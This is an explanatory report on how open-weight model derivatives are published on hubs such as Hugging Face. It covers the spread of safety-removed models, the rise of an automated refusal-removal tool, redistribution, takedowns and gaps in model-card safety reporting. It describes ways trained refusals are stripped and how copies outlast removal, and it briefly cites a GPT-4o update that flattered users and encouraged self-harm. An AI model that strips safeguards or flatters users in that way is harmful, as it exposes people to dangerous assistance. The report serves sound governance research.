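# How the release practices of modified open models relate to their safety, and what model hubs can do about high-risk uploads

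## What is a model derivative, and what is published with it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training, and a typical language model has billions of them. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file can alter those refusals. A company that releases the weights cannot monitor how others use their copies or withdraw those copies, whereas it could do both if it offered the model only through its own website.

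People share open models on model hubs, which are websites where they upload, document and download them. Hugging Face runs the largest, and others include Civitai, ModelScope and the Ollama registry. Many models on a hub are derivatives, which are models made from another model, called the base model. A derivative can be the base for another derivative, and a model's lineage is the chain of models it descends from.

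Some derivatives are safety-removed models, whose makers deliberately weakened or removed the trained refusals. Testing every upload for this would take a great deal of computing. Reading the page around an upload takes almost none, which is why release context is of interest. Release context is everything people publish or set around the weights: the documentation, the licence, the tags, the declared parent, the access settings and the uploader's account.

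### Kinds of derivative

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses Hugging Face's metadata to sort derivatives into four kinds. Derivatives made by directly editing a model's weights are a fifth kind, but the metadata has no category for them.

| Kind | What its maker does | Number on 3 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the base model further on new data, which updates its parameters | 243,502 |
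| Adapter | Trains small added modules and leaves the base model's own parameters alone | 270,177 |
| Merge | Combines the parameters of several models arithmetically, with no new training | 14,455 |
| Compressed (quantized) copy | Stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster | 124,908 |
| Edited weights | Changes selected parameters directly, without training on examples | No separate count |

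Some models must be counted in more than one category, because the four categories and the 61,386 base models add up to 714,428, while the network contains only 685,139 models. The lack of a category for directly edited models matters more for safety, because direct editing is one of the ways people make safety-removed models. On Hugging Face, uploaders have to list an edited model under one of the four existing categories or leave it undeclared. OpenCSG's *Model Tree*, which describes the same feature on another hub, has the same four categories.

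Adapters also make uploads harder to inspect. An adapter's repository (the folder of files behind a model's page) may contain only the added modules, which do nothing until a user loads them with a base model from elsewhere. A moderator would therefore need to test the adapter and base model together.

### One repository page, field by field

Suppose a company called Larkfield has released a language model, Larkfield-8B, and a schoolteacher has fine-tuned it on homework exercises and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as Larkfield-8B-Tutor. This example is invented, but it uses the real fields of a Hugging Face model page.

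Most of the page is the model card, a free-text document for human readers. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says the card should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its evaluation results. But cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a census of the site, found cards on 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. The teacher's card has two paragraphs about the exercises and doesn't mention refusals.

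The model card has a header above the free text, containing labelled values that software can read and that the hub's search filters use. Many upload tools fill in part of the header automatically, so the uploader did not always choose the values there.

One of those values is the licence. The teacher picks it from a drop-down list, or enters "other" and supplies a name and a link. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 licence types on the site, and permissive licences, which allow nearly any use and change, made up over 60% of reported licences. Larkfield-8B has a use-restricted licence, which forbids specified uses, but the teacher can still select the permissive MIT licence for Tutor. Real uploaders often do something similar.

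Next, the teacher enters the identifier of Larkfield-8B as the declared base model. The hub then displays Larkfield-8B as the parent on Tutor's page and infers whether Tutor is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or compressed copy, though the teacher can override the inference. The teacher could also have left the field empty. *modelDNA* (2026), which proposes a way to verify a model's parentage from its weights, describes the record of which model was fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system".

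The hub computes most of a model's tags from the header and adds a few of its own, such as the identifier of any research paper that the card links to. Uploaders can add any other words they like, including "education" or "uncensored", without anyone having to test the model first. One tag, "not-for-all-audiences", has a built-in effect. It puts up a notice that visitors must click through before they see the card.

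Gating is a setting separate from the model card. On Hugging Face, a model's author can require users to request access and be approved before they download the model. Approval can be automatic or manual. For gated collections of models, the author can reject a user later under either mode, which stops further downloads but doesn't remove files the user has already downloaded. Larkfield has gated its model, but the teacher has left Tutor open.

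The page also shows likes and downloads, two measures of popularity that the uploader does not supply. The download count is easy to misread. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for particular files, by default a small configuration file, and each request adds one. For GGUF, a file format common among compressed copies, every file counts, so a person who fetches a whole repository with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads. Hugging Face also says the figures are "not deduplicated by user". Software inflates them further. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of a popular program for running models whose automated tests keep downloading one old, small model that hardly anyone uses. They had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day, but outsiders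 have only the public figure.

The uploader declares the card text, the licence, the parent and any custom tags, and decides whether to gate the model. The hub computes the download count, infers some technical labels, and checks whether the files are safe as software. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner examines every file each time an uploader saves a change, and the page warns visitors if a file fails. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a second scanner, from the security company JFrog, parses code inside model files and looks for malicious uses. Both scanners protect the downloader's computer, so a model that answers every harmful request passes both if its files contain no malicious code. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) reported that, at the time of the study, nobody had to verify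 uploaders or their models before the public could download the models.

### Three generations of the same model

Larkfield's card includes a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Tutor is the first generation after Larkfield. The compliance rate is still on the parent's page, one click away, but it describes the parameters before the teacher's training changed them, and nobody has measured Tutor. Larkfield's gate doesn't apply to Tutor either, because Tutor has its own repository with its own settings. Something similar has happened with real models. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user waiting for access to gated Llama models learned from another user that ungated copies were available. This single reply shows that such copies exist, but not how common they are.

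In the second generation, a hobbyist merges Tutor with a story-writing model whose refusals somebody had removed. The base-model field accepts a list, so a careful hobbyist would name both parents. This one names only Tutor, which makes the merged model look as if it descends only from a homework helper. The licence field holds a single value, so if the parents have different licences, the hobbyist must choose one or write a custom entry.

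The third generation is a compressed copy made by a redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models, usually so that they run on home computers. Longpre and colleagues describe accounts that compress and adapt base models as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Hugging Face advises anyone who uploads a compressed version to put it in a separate repository, link it to its parent and document differences in performance. The redistributor does all of this correctly. The new page still leads back only to the merge, and from there to Tutor and Larkfield-8B, with no trace of the story-writing model. If the hobbyist later deletes the merge, even that path breaks. The download count starts again from zero as well, which spreads the model's apparent popularity over several pages. (Longpre and colleagues deal with this in some of their analyses by crediting a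 derivative's downloads to its base model.)

Nobody in this example lied, and only the hobbyist was careless. A diligent uploader could have kept all the information at every step, but Laufer and colleagues found that, in practice, model cards get shorter and licences tend to loosen from parent model to derivative.

Some model families run much deeper than three generations. One family in the census, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations, and some other lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. The IBM model had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own.

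### How many models there are

Laufer and colleagues' census covered 1.86 million models of all types, including image and speech models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which reuses the data, dates the snapshot to July 2025. Hugging Face had 371,000 models in October 2023, according to Taraghi and colleagues, and it has kept growing since the census. Wei and colleagues retrieved 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February. If the two crawls counted in the same way, the site gained about 4,500 models a day between them. *modelDNA* gives 2.9 million for July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now gives "over 3M".

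The number of derivatives among these is much less certain. Wei and colleagues could extract a valid parent for 750,495 models, or 29% of their records. The other 71% include models trained from scratch and derivatives whose makers declared no parent, and we cannot tell the two apart from the metadata. Laufer and colleagues could also count only the relationships that uploaders had logged.

Most uploads attract little attention. Longpre and colleagues kept only models with at least 200 total downloads. These made up 851,000 of 1.88 million models and accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Wu and colleagues began with 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to probably contain a model. Only 66,909 of them, about 7%, had two or more likes. A hub that wanted to examine the models people use would therefore have far fewer to check than the total number of uploads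 suggests, although a rarely downloaded model can still do harm if someone misuses it.

### Signal, cause and point of intervention

Calling a feature of a model's page a "risk factor" can mean three different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A feature of a model's release can relate to safety as a signal. Let $U$ stand for "this model readily answers harmful requests" and $T$ for "its page has the tag 'uncensored'". The tag is a signal if $P(U \mid T) > P(U)$, that is, if unsafe models are more common among those with the tag than among models in general. A researcher can test this by comparing the compliance rates of models with and without the tag. The tag counts as a signal whatever the reason for the association. Its presence can be informative even when its absence is not. An uploader who writes "uncensored" is disclosing something about the model, but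 the compressed copy in the Larkfield story has no such tag, even though it descends from a model whose refusals were removed.

It can also mean that the feature is a cause of harm. Let $H$ be some harm a person does with the model. The tag is a cause if $P(H \mid do(T)) > P(H \mid do(\text{not } T))$, where $do(T)$ means that somebody adds the tag and changes nothing else. Adding the tag doesn't change the weights or the compliance rate. Release context can therefore raise the risk only through people, by affecting who finds a model, who can get it and who manages to run it, or, less often, by supplying instructions that they copy from the card.

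That route is plausible because Hugging Face users can sort models by downloads or likes, and Wu and colleagues note that models higher in the listing are easier to find and more likely to be reused. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), users can also filter for one kind of derivative, such as compressed copies, and since June they can filter for models that will run on their own hardware. Features like these help people looking for a safety-removed model in the same way they help ordinary users. That doesn't establish how much harm the features cause, since a determined person might have found the same file without them.

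Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards, but this correlation is only weak evidence about the cause. A long card may attract users, a model's popularity may give its maker a reason to write more, or large organisations may produce both popular models and long cards.

Finally, the feature can be a point of intervention, meaning that a hub can reduce harm by acting on it. Whether harm falls depends on how uploaders and downloaders adjust. If "uncensored" were an excellent signal and a hub banned the word, uploaders could delete it and leave their models up, and the hub would lose its best way of finding them. Gating, by contrast, may reveal little about how a model behaves, since cautious developers gate well-behaved models too, but requiring it for certain uploads might keep some of them from casual users, at least until someone posted an open copy.

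## Who uploads models with their safeguards removed, and how do copies spread?

In the Larkfield example, one person removed a model's refusals, a second merged the result into another model, and a redistributor compressed the merged model. Real safety-removed models often pass between several people too. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers who makes these models, who copies them and what software uses them.

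### The survey

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 classified 5,367 of these (30%) as irrelevant, which left 12,360.

| Group | What it contains | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
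| Originals | Models whose uploader deliberately weakened or removed the refusals | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | Repackaged versions of such models, with no further removal | 8,164 |
| Merges | Combinations that include such a model | 547 |
| Datasets | Harmful training data | 178 |

The search depended on what uploaders wrote. Neither the page for the merged model in the Larkfield story nor the page for its compressed copy contained a word indicating that safeguards had been removed, so the search would have missed both unless one of the 15 accounts had published them. The true number of repositories is therefore probably higher than 12,360, although sorting errors could have made the count too high or too low.

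Most of the models are built on a few popular families. About 57% come from Western base models, mainly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The share of new uploads built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributed this rise to Qwen's wide availability, since several of the most productive accounts still worked mostly with Western models. About 41% of the repositories hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

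### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 "producers", its term for accounts that remove refusals from models. It also found at least 1,011 redistributors, which took models from public repositories and shared compressed copies. Only 24% of producers also redistributed models, so about 800 did not. The researchers saw no sign that the two groups coordinated.

Most producers (61%) published only one safety-removed model, while 22 accounts published 31% of all originals. The uploaders' advertising gives some idea of their purposes. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the pages of 11,598 models they had identified as likely to answer harmful requests. About 30% advertised sexual or other adult role-play, and fewer than 4% advertised offensive cybersecurity. The most common description, at 44%, was simply that the model was uncensored.

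Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The operators of the largest account say they are a team. They take requests from the public, and their request system has about 3,000 discussions. The person behind the third account says they belong to the same team, so the 52% may come from only two operations. The next two accounts belong to a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers (3% of the copies) and a three-person automated conversion service (2%).

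A hub deciding what to do about these accounts would want to know whether they specialise in safety-removed models or convert whatever is popular. The second-largest account clearly sought out safety-removed models, because it picked models with related keywords in their names or descriptions. The evidence is less clear for the others. 10a Labs reported that safety-removed models made up 80% of the largest account's output and 6% of the third-largest's. But the third-largest account had 364 such copies among more than 26,000 models, or about 1.4%, so the reported percentages may be unreliable.

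Businesses use the same channels as hobbyists. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a well-known producer to make a model with its safeguards removed. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged versions of it.

### What a takedown leaves behind

There are 8,164 compressed copies and 3,471 originals, an average of about 2.4 copies per original. If Hugging Face deleted an original, any copies would remain, mostly under other accounts, and would still work.

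The number of copies per original varies a lot. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or roughly nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. The average also comes from totals, and 10a Labs did not match every copy to an original. Some copies may derive from merges. Others belong to the producers themselves, so closing a producer's account would sometimes remove copies along with originals.

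Closing the three largest redistributors would remove 4,205 repositories and cut the average from 2.4 copies per original to 1.1. Deleting every original would remove fewer repositories, 3,471, and leave all 8,164 copies in place, and it would require action against more than a thousand accounts. This is why 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. The gain from closing the redistributors might not last, though, because the originals would still be online and another account could compress them again.

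After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. The researchers wrote that the models persist elsewhere as downstream copies, but they did not count how many had reappeared or how quickly. A hub would need those figures to judge whether removing such an account limits the spread of copies.

Copies also spread to other hubs. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other platforms and found 3,826 (33%). OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670, with some models on both. According to the pages there, the models came directly from Hugging Face. Smaller hubs often mirror Hugging Face's catalogue to attract users, so some of these models may have been copied without anyone choosing them individually. The researchers matched uploader and model names, so they would have missed renamed copies.

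A takedown also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

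### The jump in new originals after November 2025

An automated tool for removing refusals appeared in November 2025. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

There is fairly strong evidence that the tool caused much of this rise. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of new originals. Other methods therefore produced about 106 originals in November, above the earlier average of 89. So the tool seems to have added to production in its first month without replacing older methods.

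In the first quarter of 2026 the tool's share was 54%. If that share held for the whole later period, producers made about 183 originals a month with the tool and 155 without it. The tool would then account directly for about three quarters of the increase. Output by other methods also appears to have risen, but the rise may be overstated. The figure of 89 is an average over nearly two years, and production may already have been higher by autumn 2025. The pages for 38% of all originals do not identify the exact tool used, so some of the 155 may have been made with this one.

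People who used the tool published an average of 4.6 models each. Only 49% of them stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

Other evidence also points to a change in method. In data from July 2025, Lin and colleagues identified 548 models made by directly editing weights and 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning. By May 2026, directly edited models outnumbered those made in other ways, according to a US research consortium cited in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. According to the same report, the tool was growing in popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, in February 2026. Producers therefore seem to have adopted it a few months before it reached a wider audience.

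In an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, the tool's developer said that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. According to the report, he is working to keep the tool available if hubs take down models with their safeguards removed. If he succeeds, people could use it to make new ones even after a thorough removal campaign.

### Does application building follow ease of installation?

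10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards removed, and found 1,643. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The researchers concluded that this growth followed ease of installation more closely than the supply of models. If they are right, release context is more than a signal, because how people package and distribute a model affects how much others use it.

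Application building sped up in mid-2025, several months before the jump in new originals and around the time the Ollama registry matured. Ollama makes compressed models easy to install. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mention Ollama and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of safety-removed models, which Ollama offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications.

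A tool released in November cannot have caused growth in application building that began the previous summer, but the growing supply of modified models could still explain it. Lin and colleagues found that monthly uploads, including compressed copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, just before application building sped up. Developers may have taken a few months to build on the models already available.

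The evidence linking this growth to Ollama is also weak. 10a Labs gave no date or measure for the registry's maturing, so the growth in applications can't be compared with a particular event. Better base models or coding assistants could have increased AI applications of every kind, and the researchers did not check whether applications built on ordinary models grew just as fast. The 43% figure describes the whole collection, so it can't show whether Ollama's share rose when application building sped up. The 30% figure for the leading model family may be too high, because the researchers searched partly by model name and could more easily find applications that used well-known models.

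A stronger test would follow individual models. If a registry adds one safety-removed model but not another of similar quality and age, a researcher could compare how many new applications use each in the following months. Until someone does this, ease of installation is a plausible cause of application building, supported by a correlation but without a good estimate of how large the effect is.

### Malicious applications and criminal services

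10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader category of content that exploits the absence of safeguards. By function, 37% of the applications were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. Nine were dedicated malware generators. Most had few followers. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, or an average of around seven each. However, 110 mentioned connections to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use a model through an ordinary chat.

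The share of applications counted as malicious depends heavily on who classifies them. In Lin and colleagues' study, two security professionals reviewed GitHub repositories by hand and found 229 applications that used such models. They judged 14 of these, about 6%, to be malicious, all of which offered adult role-play or storytelling, and considered most of the rest benign. The samples also come from different dates, so neither 6% nor 25% is a firm estimate of how often people build such applications to do harm.

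Lin and colleagues also studied 853 commercial websites that advertised uncensored AI. Of these, 188 seemed to offer text generation, and the researchers could identify the underlying models for 65. Of those 65, 52 ran at least partly on open models that the researchers classed as uncensored. Adult role-play was the most common service, on 37 sites, and 10 sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers call both services malicious, but sexual role-play between adults is legal in many countries, so the evidence of crime is narrower than their totals suggest. About 71% of the 52 sites also offered ordinary or closed models.

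One role-play site shows how redistributed models reach such services. It had more than 14,000 active users, sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Its operators had renamed their models, which hid their origin, but the researchers worked out from users' discussions that two were a redistributor's compressed copies of safety-removed models.

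The most direct evidence of criminal interest comes from three underground forums, where Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings that named 61 models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build free substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to each other. The listings show that criminals know about these models and recommend them, but not how many crimes followed or how many would have happened without the models.

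### Why published counts disagree

Journalists have published figures well below the survey's 12,360. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the label for direct editing, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July. Each count covers something different, so these figures don't contradict the survey.

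| Source | Date of data | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models likely to answer harmful requests, including compressed copies and base models that never had refusals | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models listed under one removal method | Over 6,000 |
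| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The press figures are higher than the number of originals because a count by label includes copies whose uploaders kept the label. They are lower than the survey's total because many uploaders use other words, and 10a Labs searched for 55 terms. The figure of 6,000 covers one label and the figure of 6,500 covers three, so the difference between them doesn't measure two months' growth. The rise from 600 to 6,000 is a better comparison because the label is the same, but it includes new copies as well as models whose safeguards were newly removed.

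Every row in the table counts repositories, so one model uploaded in ten formats can be counted ten times. Classification errors also affect the counts. 10a Labs ran GPT-5 over the candidates once and did not check a sample by hand. When Lin and colleagues tested simpler alternatives to their own detection method, keyword matching classified 74% of models correctly and a language model 85%. If GPT-5 did no better than that language model, it misclassified about 2,600 of the 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 is newer and may well have done better, but nobody measured its accuracy on this task.

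Download figures are an even poorer guide to how many people use these models. The models that Lin and colleagues identified averaged 15,461 downloads, but only 8% had more than 10,000. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million, was an ordinary base model that the French company Mistral had never trained to refuse requests. Automated downloads inflate the figures, while a single download by a redistributor can make a model available to thousands of people.

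## What do model cards say about safety?

The searches for safety-removed models relied on what uploaders had written, much of it in model cards. A card could show downloaders how often a model answers harmful requests, but few do, partly because model cards were designed for a different problem.

### The original design

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to errors that people discovered only after companies had deployed their models. For example, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides these errors, so the paper asks developers to report accuracy separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and race together.

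"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, developers would also list out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does a single task, and a tester can mark every answer right or wrong.

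The nine sections have no entry for a chatbot's base model or for how often it refuses harmful requests, though both matter when anyone can modify the chatbot. A developer could report refusals under ethical considerations, which has subheadings for mitigations and for risks and harms, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). But the design doesn't prompt developers to test refusals or to retest them after changing the model.

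### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They found a model card for 498 (99.6%), safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%) and a reference to an acceptable use policy for 106 (21.2%).

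The last figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which Chae and colleagues left out because the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, and including them would raise the share with a policy to about 40%. The lower figure is more useful here because someone who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists. Whether a policy binds anyone depends largely on the licence, which the next section covers.

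The 75.2% figure needs more caution because it appears to rest on a keyword search. Chae and colleagues took twelve risk categories from a US government framework for generative AI and listed words for each. They counted a model as covering a category if its documentation contained at least one of that category's words. By this measure, 288 models covered information security, 256 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 183 covered harmful bias.

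Many of the search terms are common in cards that have nothing to do with safety. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and weapons risks, the two largest categories. "Environment" counts as environmental impact even when it refers to a programming environment, and "synthetic" counts as obscene or abusive content even when it refers to training data. If the schoolteacher's card for Larkfield-8B-Tutor included the phrase "Interactive exercises that build reasoning capabilities", the search would count it towards three safety categories, although the teacher wrote nothing about safety.

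A search also can't distinguish test results from disclaimers. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that developers often write general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what they tested or which failures they saw. The maker of a safety-removed model could write the same sentence, as a warning or as an advertisement, and the search would still count it.

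*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined how much detail 100 Hugging Face model cards gave on each topic. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, but often superficially. To help someone judge a derivative's safety, a card would need to give at least a result, the test that produced it and the exact model version tested. None of the published percentages measures how many cards include all three.

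### Why figures for the whole hub are much lower

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that seemed ready to use. Developers had reported some kind of evaluation for 15.9% of these and described risks, limitations or biases for 2.2%, or about 10,000 models.

They counted a model without a card as having no risk documentation, but missing cards explain little of the gap between 2.2% and 75.2%. Even if only 67% of these models had cards, as in Laufer and colleagues' census, about 3.3% of the models with cards would document risks.

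Placeholder text probably matters more. Some training programs automatically create a card with the headings from Hugging Face's template and "More information needed" under them. Chakraborti and colleagues removed this text before counting, and found risk documentation much less often than an earlier study of Hugging Face cards had. A search for "bias", one of the keywords Chae and colleagues used, would count a heading containing that word even if the section under it were empty.

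Chakraborti and colleagues also excluded gated repositories whose files they could not see, including some from large companies that write detailed cards. Excluding them probably had a small effect. A month later, Stalnaker collected data on 760,460 models for *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* and had trouble reaching the cards of only about 1%, nearly always because of gating. Including such models could have added a percentage point or two to the 2.2%.

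*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports results between these extremes. The study used software to sort information from the repositories of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard fields. The safety-risk assessment field had content for 9.8% of the models, and the technical limitations field for 16.7%. These figures could be too low, because any text the software failed to recognise counted as missing.

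Wu and colleagues read 18 cards of popular models and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Those cards were unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words, compared with 451 to 483 for cards from the wider set of popular models they were drawn from.

| Study | Models | What counts as safety content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Apparently, at least one listed keyword | 75.2% |
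| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular models with long cards | Content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied models | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Content in a safety-risk field | 9.8% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready to use | Risks, limitations or biases, without placeholder text | 2.2% |

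The studies with high figures used small samples of prominent or well-documented models and counted almost any mention of safety. Those with low figures covered far more models and used stricter definitions. Nobody has applied both kinds of definition to the same models, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the choice of models and how much from the definitions. Users will usually find some mention of safety on a famous model's page, but usually not on an obscure derivative's.

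### Which developers write about safety

Among the 500 most-downloaded models, the amount of safety-related text in a model's card depends on who made the model. Chae and colleagues found many safety keywords in the cards of Meta and Google models and few in those of Qwen models. They also used software to compare the full text of the cards, and cards from the same developer tended to cluster together. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords (R² below 0.01).

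*ES-Trace* (2026) provides separate evidence that documentation varies with the developer. It scored the cards of language models, including some specialised in writing code, on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as data governance and labour. Models in the same family differed by at most 0.65 points, while family averages ranged from 0.87 to 2.58.

Across the whole hub, more popular models still seem to be better documented. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 7,092 models whose size and training data were public, and those with more likes were somewhat more likely to have risk documentation. Wu and colleagues also found that popular models have longer cards. All 500 models in Chae and colleagues' audit are popular, so their result shows only that ranking within this group predicts little about documentation. Noise in the keyword counts would also make any real relationship look weaker.

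Even some of the most downloaded models have sparse cards. Stalnaker found an OpenAI image-recognition model with 5.8 million downloads whose card contained almost nothing except technical settings.

Chakraborti and colleagues also found that developers who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks, after adjustment for differences such as model size and team size. Among 789 models on a public leaderboard, however, an increase in accuracy of one standard deviation was associated with 53% lower odds of risk documentation. The researchers suggest that competition for high scores draws attention away from safety. The data can't confirm this, since developers who chase rankings may differ in other ways.

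The study's category for models with adult-content tags might have provided evidence about safety-removed models, but the estimate for that category was too imprecise to use (p = 0.97). This can happen when a sample contains very few models with those tags, or none that have any risk documentation.

If documentation depends on the developer, a derivative's card will reflect the habits of whoever modified the model. We can infer little about a hobbyist's card for a derivative from Google's careful card for the base model.

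### What happens to cards in derivatives

Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parent models and their derivatives. Nearly every model with a known parent or child had a card, even if it was only a few characters long. Missing cards were much more common among models with no known relatives. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long as the derivative's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters.

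About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or compressed copies, so they probably come from the software people use for training. Such software can fill in technical settings automatically, but it can't fill in how the new model responds to harmful requests unless somebody tests the model.

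Other uploaders reuse the parent's card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found 993 cards in 1,000 leading repositories, then discarded those of all derivatives to keep only original text, because these "often extend the base model's card". This is consistent with the finding that cards get shorter, since an average can include both long copied cards and very short new ones.

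A short automatic card leaves readers without information, and a copied card can mislead them. If the teacher had pasted Larkfield's card onto Tutor's page, readers might have assumed that Larkfield's low compliance rate described Tutor.

Someone other than a model's owner may write its card. Stalnaker read 100 cards by hand and found two, both for Microsoft models, that Hugging Face's staff had written because Microsoft had not. The staff could draw on a research paper about the models, but most hobbyists' derivatives have no such paper.

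### Why cards stay incomplete

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models.

Producers mostly blamed a lack of time. About 64% said deadlines always or often prevented complete documentation, and 38.5% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording every detail. 28% had no clear standard for what to include, and 28% saw little demand for detail. Only about 13% cited competition. Risk sections may suffer most from lack of time, because respondents in an internal Hugging Face study cited by Chakraborti and colleagues said these sections took the longest and were the hardest to complete.

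The two groups also differed over what matters most in choosing a model:

| Information | Producers who called it critical | Consumers who called it critical |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Consumers worried more about quality than origin. When asked to choose their three main concerns about reusing models, 42% chose performance that falls short of the developer's claims, and 32% chose incomplete or unclear documentation. The survey explains why model cards generally lack detail, but because neither list of options included refusals or compliance with harmful requests, it can't show whether developers want safety information or would read it.

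Producers and consumers also expected to find information in different places. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of 20 types of information. Most producers (67.5%) put training settings in the README, the main text file in a repository, while 42% of consumers looked for them in a configuration file. Similarly, 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README, while consumers most often looked for them in the model card (38%). This second difference may be partly one of terminology, because Hugging Face displays the README as the model card.

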